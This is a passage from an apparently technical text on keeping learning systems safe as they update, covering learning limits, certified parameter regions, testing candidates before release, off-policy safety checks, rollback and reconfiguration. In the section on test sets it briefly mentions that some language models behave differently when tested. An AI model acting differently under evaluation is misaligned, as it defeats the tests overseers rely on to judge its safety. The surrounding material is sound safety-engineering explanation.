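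1. Describe the conditions outside the domain and find out which could be hazardous. A drone that the wind has blown out to sea, for example, may not be able to land safely.
2. Show that the system recognises the boundary in time, both when leaving and when returning, and does not flip rapidly between the two. Sensors are slow and noisy, so a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit.
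3. Examine each change between autonomous and human control. A ship in a channel of varying width may keep handing control to its crew and taking it back, sometimes when they are not ready.
4. Choose the response with the least risk. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise back into its domain. A car cannot change the weather and needs a different response. A satellite that loses contact can turn its solar panels to the sun, point its antenna at the ground and listen for commands.
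5. Record which risks each group of people is prepared to bear, and justify the chosen strategy against that record.
6. Verify that the system really carries out the strategy.

Hawkins and colleagues list several problems with handing control to a person as a fallback. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention, and they lose the skills to take over. It can also be unclear who is in control. In experiments they cite, drivers took around 35 seconds to steer stably after taking over an automated car. At 10 m/s, the car covers 350 m in that time, more than twenty times the 15 m it needs to stop. A car whose fallback is its driver must therefore remain fail-operational for at least half a minute.

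The fifth item on the list is partly ethical. The people who bear a car's risk, such as passengers and other road users, are usually not the engineers who judge it acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to document and communicate the basis for that judgement.

The guidance covers only work done before deployment, and the conclusions of that work may no longer hold once the system learns new behaviour. Suppose the parcel robot's developers verified its emergency stop at 2 m/s, and the robot then learns to deliver faster by driving at 3 m/s. With the same brakes, its braking distance more than doubles, and it may no longer be able to stop before the edge of the pavement. The developers must either prevent the robot from learning such speeds or verify the stop again at 3 m/s. They also have to revisit the strategy when the robot's surroundings change, for example when a city repaints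 its pavements.

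## Limiting the learning rule so that it stays within safe configurations

The surest way to stop the parcel robot from learning a speed at which it cannot brake in time is to cap the speed it can learn. If its developers verified the emergency stop at speeds up to 2 m/s, they can set the cap at 2 m/s, and the software can then try any lower speed without a new verification. More generally, designers find a set of configurations that they can prove safe and build the learning step so that it cannot produce any other. This is the first defence, because it acts before an unsafe configuration exists.

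### A controller with one adjustable number

Consider a controller that keeps a temperature near its target. If x is the present error in degrees, the error after the next step is

(a − k)x.

The number a describes how the equipment behaves, and engineers know only that it lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The learner adjusts k, the strength of the correction.

The error shrinks as long as a − k lies between −1 and 1. When a is 1.2, k must be more than 0.2, and when a is 0.8, k must be less than 1.8. So every k between 0.2 and 1.8 is stable for all the equipment the engineers expect.

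After a few misleading measurements, the learner might propose a k of 2.0. If a is 0.8, each step then multiplies the error by −1.2. The temperature overshoots its target by more each time, and after ten steps the error is about six times as large as at the start. To prevent this, the designers add a rule that replaces any proposal above 1.7 with 1.7 and any below 0.3 with 0.3. With k at 1.7, the factor a − k lies between −0.9 and −0.5, so the error shrinks by at least a tenth at every step. The designers keep the limit below 1.8 because at 1.8 the error could swing back and forth forever without shrinking.

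Engineers call this *clipping*, the simplest case of *projection*, which replaces a forbidden setting with the nearest permitted one. The rule has to clip the learner's stored value as well as the value the controller uses. Otherwise the stored value could drift up to 5 while the controller runs at 1.7, and the learner would need a long time to bring it back down when conditions changed.

A stable setting can still be unsafe. If draughts can add as much as 1 degree of error at every step, the accumulated error can approach 1/(1 − r) degrees, where r is the largest possible size of a − k. When k is 1.7, that limit is 10 degrees. If the hazard begins at 5 degrees, r must not exceed 0.8, so the designers have to narrow the range for k to between 0.4 and 1.6.

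In this example the learner may change k at every step, because the error shrinks at each step for every permitted value of k. But when several quantities interact, switching between settings that are each stable can cause instability.

### Many parameters

With one learned number, the safe settings form an unbroken interval and engineers only need to check its ends, but limiting two numbers is harder. If k is the product of two positive learned numbers, k₁ and k₂, much as a neural network multiplies a signal by one weight after another, then whether a k₁ of 2 is safe depends on k₂. Engineers could restrict each number to between 0.55 and 1.30, which would keep the product between 0.30 and 1.69, a safe range. But these limits exclude the pair 2 and 0.5, whose product of 1 is the best value of k. If k were the product of ten numbers with equal ranges, each could vary only from about 0.89 to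 1.05.

A neural network may have millions of weights, with no formula for which combinations are safe. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find a connected region around the network's current weights in which every setting meets a stated requirement. Finding the largest region exactly is intractable, so the method searches for the largest one with a simple shape, such as a box that gives each weight its own range. The algorithm alternates between enlarging the box and shrinking it where the network's worst possible performance would break the requirement. Developers can then train the network by any method and on any data, as long as they project the result back into the box.

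Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried this on image recognition, hate-speech classification and the adaptation of a model to several languages. Networks that train on a new task often lose what they learned earlier, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The usual remedies discourage it but offer no guarantee. The team reports that its method prevented forgetting at least as well as those remedies and also gave a guarantee.

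Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, apply the idea to *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The learned rule that chooses its actions is its *policy*. Their method has three steps:

1. Engineers label every action that has any chance of leading straight to an unsafe state. The software then lists the states in which at least one action is unsafe, together with the safe actions in each.
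2. The software computes a box around the weights of a safe policy. To do so, it passes whole ranges of weights through the network and checks that a safe action always comes out on top in every listed state.
3. The policy trains on a new task, and after each training step the software clips every weight back into the box.

Anisimov and colleagues ran their tests in two small grid worlds, Poisoned Apple and Frozen Lake, where an agent has to avoid holes in the ice. Policies trained inside the box remained safe on the original task and performed competitively on the new one. For comparison, they also tested policies trained by a common method that penalises changes to important weights. Those policies could lose their safe behaviour, because a large enough reward outweighs the penalty.

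This guarantee covers only hazards in the original task, so an agent could still fall into a hole that exists only in the new one. It also assumes that the agent always takes its top-ranked action, whereas a system that learns while in use usually has to try other actions sometimes. The tests used worlds small enough for a computer to list every dangerous state. *Physical AI* still lists continual adaptation as an open problem in robotics.

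### Changing a plan instead of a number

Some systems learn by changing the structure of a plan rather than a numerical value, so clipping can't limit their updates. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, worked out which changes to a plan preserve its safety properties and which require checking the plan again.

Her plans are *finite automata*, diagrams of states joined by arrows. Each state is a subtask, and each arrow has a condition listing the actions that move the plan to the next state. In her example, a far rover collects samples on another planet and hands them to an intermediary rover, which takes them to a lander. Two required properties are that the intermediary never delivers while the lander is transmitting, and that whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives something. A *model checker* verifies such properties by searching every state the combined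 plan can reach.

Gordon's central proof concerns the sequences of actions that a plan permits. Deleting an arrow or narrowing its condition can only remove sequences, so any property that held for all the original sequences also holds for those that remain. A lander with a damaged transmitter can therefore delete its transmit action without a new check. Adding an arrow or widening a condition can create new sequences, which may violate the property.

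Moving a condition from one arrow to another is a mixed case. If the new arrow already existed, or leads back to the state it starts from, no action becomes possible that was impossible before, so every "never" rule still holds. An "eventually" rule may fail. A rover that learns to wait instead of moving on does nothing forbidden, but it might wait for ever and never hand over its samples. For a single plan, the results are as follows:

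| Change to the plan | "Never" rules | "Eventually" rules |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an arrow or narrow its condition | Preserved | Preserved |
| Move a condition to an existing arrow from the same state, or to a loop | Preserved | Need a new check |
| Move a condition to a new arrow to another state | Need a new check | Need a new check |
| Add an arrow or widen a condition | Need a new check | Need a new check |

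When several agents each learn their own plan, only the guarantees for deleting and narrowing still hold. Widening a condition in one agent's plan can open a new path in the combined plan.

A learner restricted to deleting and narrowing would never need a new check, but it could only do less than before. Gordon notes that it might end up with a plan that permits nothing. Learning new behaviour requires additions, so she also looked for faster ways to check them. Her incremental methods rely on the old plan having passed and examine only what the change could affect.

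She timed the checks on random plans for three agents with up to 45 states each, which combine into 91,125 joint states. After a condition was widened, a full check of a "never" rule took 0.2 seconds. The incremental check took about two millionths of a second, because it only looked at the newly permitted actions. For "eventually" rules, a full check took 48 minutes on average and her quickest test took six millionths of a second, nearly half a billion times faster.

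That test gained its speed by allowing false alarms. It never passed a bad change, but half of its verdicts on 45-state plans and a third on 25-state plans were wrong rejections. A more thorough incremental method raised no false alarms but still took 40 minutes, and its advantage over the full check was not statistically significant. Gordon argues that an agent can tolerate the false alarms because it has time to try many other changes. This is less convincing when the agent needs one particular change. For instance, the quick test rejects any widening that adds a new occasion for the far rover to deliver, even if the lander would always respond.

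Gordon's approach also cannot handle plans with random transitions or rules with deadlines. It can handle the rule "the valve eventually closes", but the water heater needs the rule "the valve closes within 2 seconds".

### Enlarging the certified region as data arrive

Designers set the limits on a learner before deployment, when they know least about the individual machine. Data from operation can justify wider limits. In the temperature example, suppose k is 1 and the error falls from 1 degree to 0.05 degrees in one step, which implies that a is 1.05. If the second reading could be wrong by 0.05 degrees, a lies between 1.0 and 1.1 instead of between 0.8 and 1.2. The learner can now use any k from 0.2 to 1.9 and still remove at least a tenth of the error at each step.

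*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees (2017)* turned this idea into a procedure for learning controllers. The certified region there consists of states of the machine rather than settings of the controller. It is the region of attraction of the current policy. The procedure runs in a loop:

1. Engineers supply an initial policy with a small certified region.
2. The algorithm picks a state and an action inside the region that would teach it most about the machine, and that it can try without leaving the region.
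3. It uses the measured result to improve a statistical model of the machine, including the model's uncertainty.
4. It looks for the policy with the largest region that it can certify under the improved model. For this, it checks at closely spaced states that a Lyapunov function would fall, as in the steering example.
5. It starts again with the new policy and the larger region.

As long as the model's assumptions hold, the certified region always lies inside the true one, so any error is on the safe side.

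Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) point out in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* that the grid of states to be checked grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the machine. With 100 points for each quantity, two quantities need 10,000 checks and six need a trillion. A quadcopter's position, orientation and their rates of change already make twelve quantities, which need 10²⁴ checks.

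In *Learning a Low-dimensional Representation of a Safe Region for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2020) treat systems with more than six state variables as high-dimensional. They compress the state of such a system, usually to two or three numbers, and use simulations to estimate how likely the full state is to be safe. They then correct the estimate with data from the real machine. They illustrated the method with a quadcopter and found the result more reliable than earlier simplifications. But safe and unsafe states can look identical after compression, so the method gives only a probability of safety, not a proof like the 2017 procedure.

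Even a proof holds only for the model it assumes. The single temperature measurement justified a wider range because a was assumed to be fixed. If a varies with the load and later drops to 0.8, a k of 1.9 multiplies the error by −1.1 and the temperature swings grow. The original range would have prevented this. More data help only if they come from the conditions the machine will later run in, and a system that stays inside its certified region collects no data from outside it.

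Anisimov and colleagues compare nine methods for learning safely, six of which offer formal guarantees. All six need prior knowledge about safety, such as a model of the machine, a model of possible damage or a list of unsafe actions. If that knowledge is wrong, the learner can obey its limits and still cause an accident.

### Limits on averages

Many safe reinforcement learning methods limit violations only on average over many runs. A delivery robot allowed to leave the pavement on 1 per cent of its trips could still roll into the road about once a day if it made 100 trips a day. Zhou and colleagues warn that violations remain likely under such limits, especially early in learning, because these methods don't use a model of the machine that could predict violations.

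A guarantee about network weights can have the same weakness. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also certify an average, which in their experiments is the error rate on a task. A network certified to misclassify at most 5 per cent of pedestrian images could miss every person in a wheelchair if such people appear in only 2 per cent of the images. The guarantee itself also has some probability of being false, because the developers estimate the average from a finite sample.

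Other methods limit the probability of a violation during a run. According to Anisimov and colleagues, the bound in one such method, SPoRt, grows with the length of the run until it is uninformative. If the bound were the sum of a 0.1 per cent risk at each step, it would reach 100 per cent after 1,000 steps. For hazards that could kill, designers need a limit that holds at every step or a separate safeguard that does not depend on the average.

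### When the limit is too tight

A strict limit can also exclude the behaviour that learning was meant to find. A box that contains only the present weights is safe but prevents all learning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore maximise the size of the box, but they note that a large box may extend mostly in directions that do not help with the next task. Developers who have a little data from that task can use it to extend the box in useful directions.

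The network also has less room to learn as guarantees accumulate. If it must stay safe on three earlier tasks, its configuration has to stay within the overlap of three safe regions, and each new task can only make that overlap smaller. Developers who keep some data from the old tasks can compute one region for all of them, which may leave more room. Otherwise, the network may eventually be unable to learn anything useful without a new verification.

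In the worst case, the limit itself keeps the system in danger. If a fault in the temperature controller's equipment raises a to 2.8, a k of 2.8 would remove the error in a single step, but the rule clips k to 1.7 and the error grows by 10 per cent at each step. Removing the limit would be reckless, because a broken sensor could lead the learner to propose the same k while a is still 0.8, and the error would then double at every step. If the learner keeps proposing values beyond its limit, engineers therefore have reason to distrust either the data or the model. The controller should hand over to a fallback that works in either case, if one exists, until they find out which is wrong.

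## Testing an update before it takes effect

Sometimes no proof covers what a system has learned, or the useful behaviour lies outside the proven limits. Developers can then let the system learn on the side and test the result before it controls anything. Suppose the parcel robots have recorded a winter of deliveries, and their developers train a new steering network on the records. The new network is a *candidate*. The old one keeps driving the robots while the candidate goes through five steps:

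1. **Freezing.** The developers stop the candidate from learning and store an exact copy, because a test result applies only to the version they tested. A separate copy can go on learning.
2. **Regression tests.** They run the candidate on a fixed set of cases that earlier versions handled correctly, along with every past accident and near miss. If the system follows a plan, a formal recheck such as Gordon's belongs here too.
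3. **Shadow running.** The candidate receives live sensor data and computes its steering commands, but the robot ignores them. The developers study the cases where the two networks disagree.
4. **Staged release.** A few robots use the candidate for real, and the developers increase the share in steps.
5. **Acceptance or rollback.** By rules they fixed beforehand, the developers either adopt the candidate everywhere or carry out a *rollback*, a return to an earlier approved configuration.

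A system can install a candidate update without letting it control behaviour. *Physical AI* notes that releasing new weights does not by itself activate them on a robot, so a robot can have the candidate installed for weeks without acting on its outputs.

These steps suit updates that come weekly or monthly. The insulin pump adjusts every five minutes, which leaves no time for them, so its safety has to depend on limits to its learning.

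Shadow running is harmless, but it shows only part of the candidate's behaviour. If the old network steers left round a puddle and the candidate would have gone right, the robot goes left and the test doesn't show what would have happened on the right. The candidate then computes its next command from a position it would not have reached. Small steering errors that would add up if the candidate were steering also stay hidden, because the old network keeps correcting the robot's position.

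Only real use can expose such errors, and staged release limits the harm they do. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots makes 10,000 trips a day, and a robot running the candidate rolls into the road once in every 100 trips. If the whole fleet switched at once, there would be about 100 such failures on the first day. If only ten robots switched, there would be about one. But ten robots need 30 days to make 3,000 trips, so staged release also delays good updates.

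Before the test, developers should set acceptance rules that state what counts as a failure, how many trips the candidate must make and which results lead to a rollback. If they settle these points afterwards, they will be tempted to explain away a failure that would spoil months of work. If they discard the result and repeat the test, a bad candidate gets another chance to pass by luck.

### How many trials a test needs

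Suppose the candidate fails on each trip with probability p, independently of the other trips. The chance that it completes n trips without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, that chance is about 5 per cent when np is 3. After n trips without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

To show that the robot fails less than once in 1,000 trips, the developers need about 3,000 trips without a failure. If their rules allow one failure, they need about 4,700.

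The 5 per cent is the chance that a candidate at the unacceptable rate passes. A candidate that has passed can have a much higher chance of being bad. Suppose 90 of every 100 candidates fail once in 1,000 trips and the other ten never fail. On average, 4.5 of the 90 pass along with the ten good ones, so nearly a third of the accepted candidates are bad.

A good candidate can also fail the test. One that fails only once in 10,000 trips, ten times better than required, still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trips.

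The trips must also be independent and resemble real use. If ten robots drive up and down the same dry street for a month, they repeat much the same trial thousands of times and provide little evidence about how they drive on ice.

### Why repeated learning weakens the test

A learning system keeps producing candidate updates. Suppose 20 in a row each fail on average once in 1,000 trips, a rate just high enough to be unacceptable, and each is tested independently on 3,000 trips. Each test has a 95 per cent chance of stopping its candidate. The chance that all 20 are stopped is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 64 per cent.

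The developers can bring the overall risk back to 5 per cent by dividing it equally among the 20 tests, which allows each test a 0.25 per cent chance of passing a bad candidate. Since e⁻⁶ is about 0.0025, every candidate now needs about 6,000 trips without a failure, and the 20 tests together need 120,000. The stricter test also rejects more good candidates. The one that fails once in 10,000 trips now has a 45 per cent chance of being rejected.

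The number of trips needed to test each candidate grows slowly with the number of updates, but the total grows quickly. Daily updates for a year would need about 8,900 trips each, or more than 3 million altogether. Developers who test less often can test each update more thoroughly, which is a reason to combine many small changes into one update.

This division requires the developers to know how many updates there will be. If they don't, they can allow 2.5 per cent for the first test, 1.25 per cent for the second, and keep halving the allowance for each later one, so the total never exceeds 5 per cent. The twentieth candidate would then need almost 17,000 trips. In *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Liu and Xiong (2026) use this halving rule for a program that learns which of several AI agents to call next. In each round they train several candidates that depart from the current version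 by different amounts, and estimate their gains on fresh test runs. If they cannot show with enough confidence that any candidate is an improvement, they keep the current version and stop the learning. They report that the method accepted no harmful update in their controlled tests.

### Judging a candidate from old records

Testing a bad update in the real world can hurt people. *Safe policy improvement* avoids some of these tests by using records of what the old policy did. It aims to find a new policy that is, with high probability, at least about as good as the old one.

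Suppose the robots choose between the high street and a canal path. The old policy takes the canal path on 20 per cent of trips, and the candidate would take it on 60 per cent. In a log of 100 trips, 18 of the 20 canal trips and 56 of the 80 high-street trips were on time.

To estimate how the candidate would have done, the developers weight each trip by how much more often the candidate would have made that choice. Each canal trip counts 0.6/0.2 = 3 times, and each high-street trip counts 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times. The estimate is

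(18 × 3 + 56 × 0.5)/100 = 82 per cent on time,

compared with 74 per cent for the old policy.

The canal trips may have gone well by luck, and the weighting triples the effect of any luck. The developers therefore calculate a *lower confidence bound*, a figure that should exceed the true value in no more than 5 per cent of such calculations. The usual bell-curve approximation gives a bound of about 65 per cent here. That is below 74 per cent, so the robots keep the old policy. If 1,000 trips had given the same proportions, the bound would be about 77 per cent and the developers could accept the candidate.

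The method works less well when a trip involves many choices, because the weights multiply. If the candidate is three times as likely as the old policy to make each of ten recorded choices, that trip gets a weight of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 and can outweigh the rest of the log.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, used such a bound to decide whether to accept a new policy. They had published a way to calculate the bound earlier that year, in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. The user chooses a minimum performance and an allowed probability δ of wrongly accepting a policy. The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to find one candidate and the rest to test it. If the candidate's lower bound is below the minimum, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in use. It tests only one candidate because testing two on the same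 records could double the chance of a wrong acceptance.

Thomas and colleagues tested the rule on a small grid world, a simulated car that has to rock its way out of a valley, and advertising data from a large company, allowing an error rate of 5 per cent. On the car task, the rule with their most cautious bound never changed the policy after 50 recorded runs, but found improvements after 900. With another bound, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, the rule could accept an improvement after as few as 50 runs, though its error rate can then exceed 5 per cent. In the experiments with repeated updates, the rate of wrong acceptances stayed below 0.6 per cent on the car task, and there were none on the other two.

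For repeated updates, Thomas and colleagues recommended adding the old test records to each new test. Those records had already influenced which candidates the algorithm proposed, so the later tests were no longer independent of the learning. They expected the caution built into their strictest bound to outweigh the resulting bias, but their proof does not cover this bias.

The 2015 paper also wrongly put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k updates at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With 20 updates and a δ of 5 per cent, kδ is 100 per cent, so the guarantee no longer limits the risk. He left open whether the tighter limit of 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, which gives the 64 per cent above, also holds when successive tests share training data.

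### Changing the policy only where there are enough records

Developers can restrict changes to situations that the log covers well, instead of accepting or rejecting a whole policy. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes proposed one such method, SPIBB, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017; final version 2019). SPIBB counts how often the log contains each action in each state. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy must choose that action with the same probability as the old one. It can move the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action looks best.

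Suppose the old policy chooses among four actions with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and only the fourth has too few records. The new policy keeps the fourth at 10 per cent and gives the other 90 per cent to the best of the first three.

Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with other methods on a grid of 25 squares, where an agent moves in the intended direction only 75 per cent of the time. They generated a new log and trained new policies 100,000 times, then looked at the average result and the worst 1 per cent. Ordinary learning improved on the old policy on average, but fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even when the log was large. The old policy had tried some actions only once or twice, and a lucky outcome made them look much better than they were.

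A looser variant of SPIBB can lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it. On the grid, it outperformed the old policy even in the worst 1 per cent of runs and did slightly better there than the original, but only the original has a proof. In randomly generated problems where the old policy was poor and the log was small, both versions were too cautious, and ordinary learning did better.

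In a simulated helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues used a neural network and replaced exact counts with a measure of how similar the recorded states were. Ordinary learning made the helicopter perform worse on average, while SPIBB improved its average performance. With a high enough threshold, SPIBB also improved the worst 10 per cent of runs.

The proof requires far more data than these experiments used. For the 25-square grid, the formula that Laroche and colleagues start from requires about 8 million records of every action in every square to limit the possible loss to 0.1, when the old policy scores 0.4 and the best possible one scores 0.6. Their experiments used thresholds such as 20 records. The good results are therefore evidence that the method works on those tasks, but the theorem adds little support.

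### Newer results

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) reduces the data needed by pooling records. If a robot slips with the same probability on every icy square, a slip on one square helps estimate the probability for all of them. Pooling cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. But a wrong estimate then affects every icy square at once, and in the worst runs pooling produced larger losses than ordinary SPIBB.

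These losses stayed within the theoretical limit, but that limit can be too large to be useful. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, it was about 41 points with one threshold and 19 with a higher one. If each round is worth one point, the largest possible drop is 40 points, from winning every round to losing every round.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets the learner abstain when it is unsure and leaves those cases to the old policy. The combined policy takes over only if the lower confidence bound shows an improvement over the old one.

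All these methods compare average performance, so they can miss a rare hazard, just as a limit on average violations can. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) object that SPIBB assumes the old policy is safe and gives no safety guarantee for the new one.

They therefore use the log to build a *shield*, which removes actions that are too dangerous:

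1. They estimate from the log how often each action leads to each outcome, and add a margin of error.
2. They assume the worst probabilities within those margins and calculate the risk of reaching an unsafe state.
3. They remove every action whose risk exceeds a chosen limit, from the old policy as well as the new one.

The margin for an action with N records is √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)), where δ is the error allowance for that estimate. With 100 records and a δ of 5 per cent, the margin is about 14 percentage points. The total error allowance has to be divided among all the estimates, which makes each δ smaller and the margins wider.

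Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on four simulated tasks, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. The shield helped most when there was little data. In a maze with moving ghosts, the worst 1 per cent of runs with the shield did better than the average without it. In randomly generated problems with small logs, the shielded policies still carried some risk of ending in a trap. The method also requires advance knowledge of which states are unsafe and which outcomes each action can have.

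### When a candidate passes but is still unsafe

Every test of this kind assumes that future use will resemble the test. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes, and mention that companies often retrain advertising systems daily for this reason. The robots can learn little about summer crowds from winter records. An update can also change the conditions it will operate in. If faster deliveries attract more orders, more robots will meet on the same pavements, which no robot in the trial will have experienced.

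A test set also becomes less useful each time developers use its results to change the system. Suppose they retrain the steering network whenever it fails on one of 200 test routes, until it passes them all. The network may then handle those 200 routes but still fail on a new one. Developers can keep some routes secret and use each only once, but new routes cost money. Even a secret test may give misleading results if the system behaves differently when tested, as some language models do.

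Acceptance should not depend on the measure used for learning either. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a language model writes N answers and a scoring program picks the one it scores highest. On a set of school mathematics problems, the average score of the chosen answers kept rising with N, but the share that were correct peaked and then fell, because larger sets of answers contained more wrong ones that the scoring program overrated. An acceptance rule based on the score would have approved larger values of N even as the answers got worse.

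Schweisthal and colleagues instead estimate the true result from a separate record of whether answers were correct. They calculate a lower bound on the improvement for each value of N, adjust the bounds for having tried several values, and go back to a single answer if no bound is positive. The guarantee is reliable only for large samples.

Rare events may be missing from the log. If a hazard occurs once in 10,000 trips, a log of 3,000 trips has a 74 per cent chance of not containing it. Weighting the records differently doesn't help, because if the log contains no accidents, the estimated accident rate is zero whatever the weights. Reweighting also can't make up for actions that the old policy never took. If the old robots never crossed tram tracks, the log has no data on how often the candidate would get stuck on them.

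Thomas and colleagues score the worst result as zero, so this gap can only make a candidate's estimated performance too low, which is a cautious error. But if developers use the same method to estimate the number of accidents, the missing actions make that number too low as well, and the candidate looks safer than it is. Developers therefore have to create rare cases deliberately, in simulation or on a closed track.

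### What a rollback does not restore

Restoring the old network may take only seconds, but it doesn't undo other changes the candidate made while it was running. Suppose the candidate mistakes shadows for kerbs and marks 40 crossings as blocked on a map that all the robots share. After the rollback, the old network has to use the faulty map, although nobody has tested how it drives with one. The errors also affect the many robots outside the trial.

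The next candidate may also wrongly learn from the trial records that those crossings are impassable. If the log does not show which version was driving, estimates from old records will be unreliable too. The weights in those estimates depend on how likely each choice was under the policy that made it, so the developers would be dividing by the wrong probabilities.

Restoring the old settings does not undo a candidate update's physical effects. If the candidate has given an insulin pump's wearer too much insulin, the old settings may be wrong for the next few hours, because the wearer needs less insulin than usual until the excess wears off.

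Developers can prepare for some of this by saving the map, the stored data and the permissions together with the network, and by keeping the candidate's changes to the map separate until they accept the candidate. They can also label each record with the version that produced it, forbid irreversible actions during the trial, and rehearse the rollback beforehand. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built on language models, lists rollback mechanisms and versioned logs among an agent's basic components.

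The old configuration may also have become unsafe during the trial. If the robots' brakes have worn or the city has repainted its pavements, the developers have to recheck the old network before it controls the robots again. Until then, the robots should use their fallback or stay parked.

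## Moving from one configuration to another

After developers accept a candidate configuration, the robots must switch to it, often while they are working. The switch can be dangerous even if the old and new configurations are both safe, so Diemert and Weber's definition of a safe adaptation covers the steps as well as the result.

### Why two safe configurations are not enough

A system can fail if it runs for a while with only some of its parts changed. In a token ring, computers pass round a token, and only the computer holding it may use a shared resource. *Reasoning about Reconfigurations of Distributed Systems* (2021) points out that if someone removes the computer holding the token, the others wait for ever. If someone adds a computer that brings its own token, two computers may use the resource at once. Either ring would have worked if it had started with exactly one token.

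A change can also mix up the order of operations. Suppose an insulin pump's old software checks the glucose level, then the previous dose, and then delivers insulin. The new software reverses the two checks. If the change comes after the old software has checked glucose and the new software starts at its second step, the pump checks glucose again and delivers insulin without checking the previous dose. *An Empirical Comparison of Formalisms for Modelling and Analysis of Dynamic Reconfiguration* (2016) gives a condition that rules this out. The system's actions before the change, followed by any actions it may take afterwards, must form a sequence that the new configuration could have produced by itself.

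Controllers also store values that a new controller may need. When the water heater is at its target temperature, its heating power comes from the accumulated gap multiplied by a gain. If a new controller starts with an accumulated gap of zero, the heating stops until the water has cooled. Copying the old value can be worse. If the new gain is twice as large, the heating power doubles, and the water may overheat before the controller corrects it. The software has to halve the copied value to keep the power the same.

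Some systems cannot pause long enough to change configuration. Telschig (2023), in *Evolving Distributed Embedded Applications during Operation*, describes a bottling plant where a scanner reads the barcode on each passing bottle and a switch just behind it diverts some bottles to another conveyor, so the software may have only a few milliseconds to decide. Wilkinson (2009), in *Towards Certifiable Reconfigurable Real-time Mission Critical Software Systems*, describes a more persistent problem he calls *configuration thrashing*, in which a system spends so much computing power on reconfiguring that it misses the deadlines of its real work.

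Finally, the machine may be in a physical state that only the old controller can handle. If the parcel robot is at a steep angle to the path, a steering controller for slow driving might bring it back in line, while one for fast driving would let it run into the road.

### Assured reconfiguration

Strunk and Knight wanted to prove that a system avoids such problems. Strunk and Knight, in *Assured Reconfiguration of Embedded Real-Time Software* (2004), define reconfiguration as the process in which a system stops operating under one specification and starts operating under another. Designers fix the set of specifications beforehand. In the version that Knight presented in 2005, a reconfiguration begins when an application sends a signal, and ends when all applications have finished initialising or another signal arrives. It must satisfy these conditions:

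- The new configuration suits the circumstances, such as the available power and any damage.
- The reconfiguration finishes within its required time.
- The *system invariant*, a condition that must always be true, holds throughout the reconfiguration.
- The sequence of signals obeys an additional restriction. Without one, new signals could keep interrupting the change so that it never finished.

These conditions are hard to prove directly for a large program, so the 2004 method derives them from simpler properties of its modules. Each module can work at several service levels and has a precondition for each. It also has a postcondition, which describes the minimum state its data must be in for the application to continue in some form. The developer proves, for example, that the postcondition holds whenever none of the module's functions is running. This is provable because other parts of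 the program can reach the module's data only through its interface. If a check fails, a signal passes up through the modules, and each puts its data into an acceptable state. A separate mechanism then chooses the new specification and has each module meet its precondition for the new level. The developer also proves time limits for these operations.

Strunk and Knight's example was a NASA system that warns pilots of objects on the runway. Its four specifications are to monitor the runway and its surroundings, to monitor only the runway, to stop and alert the pilots, and to alert the pilots and command the aircraft to climb.

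*Assured Reconfiguration of Fail-Stop Systems* (2005) extends the proof to programs that run concurrently. Knight's team wrote the general proof for PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and developers of a new system can reuse that proof. They describe their applications, operating environment, configurations and permitted transitions, and PVS lists the statements they must prove to show that their system fits the general model. PVS took more than three and a half hours to check the proof of one general property, but developers need not redo that proof for each system.

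Knight demonstrated this on the avionics of his hypothetical unmanned aircraft, which have separate applications for the sensors, flight control, autopilot and pilot interface. The avionics have eight configurations, which depend on whether the rudder works, whether power comes from the alternator or the battery, and how much of the autopilot is available. On battery power, for instance, the autopilot is off.

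Suppose the rudder sticks hard over to the left while the aircraft is in full service. The change takes four *frames*, the fixed time slots in which the applications run:

| Frame | What the applications do | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sensor application signals the fault; the others run normally | The invariant holds |
| 2 | All applications prepare for a possible reconfiguration | Every application meets its postcondition |
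| 3 | Flight control prepares to compensate for the rudder; the others run normally | Flight control meets its transition condition; the invariant holds for the others |
| 4 | All applications run normally in the new configuration | The invariant holds |

PVS generated 75 statements to prove. Most resulted from the way the team had used PVS, and most of the others were trivial. The team proved them all, though Knight warned that larger systems could be harder.

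The proof covers only the logic of the change. Engineers would still have to show that the aircraft stays under control for four frames with its rudder hard over. The method also requires a list of configurations, which will not include newly learned ones. Developers could treat all the settings within a proven range as one configuration, or prove the statements again for each update.

### The changeover step by step

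For a learned update, a changeover can follow five steps:

1. **Reach a quiet point.** Each affected part finishes its current operation and does not start another. The pump would wait until it had finished a dose and recorded it.
2. **Transfer the state.** The software copies the old controller's memory, converts it where necessary, and keeps the original.
3. **Start the new configuration.** It runs on live data but does not yet control anything.
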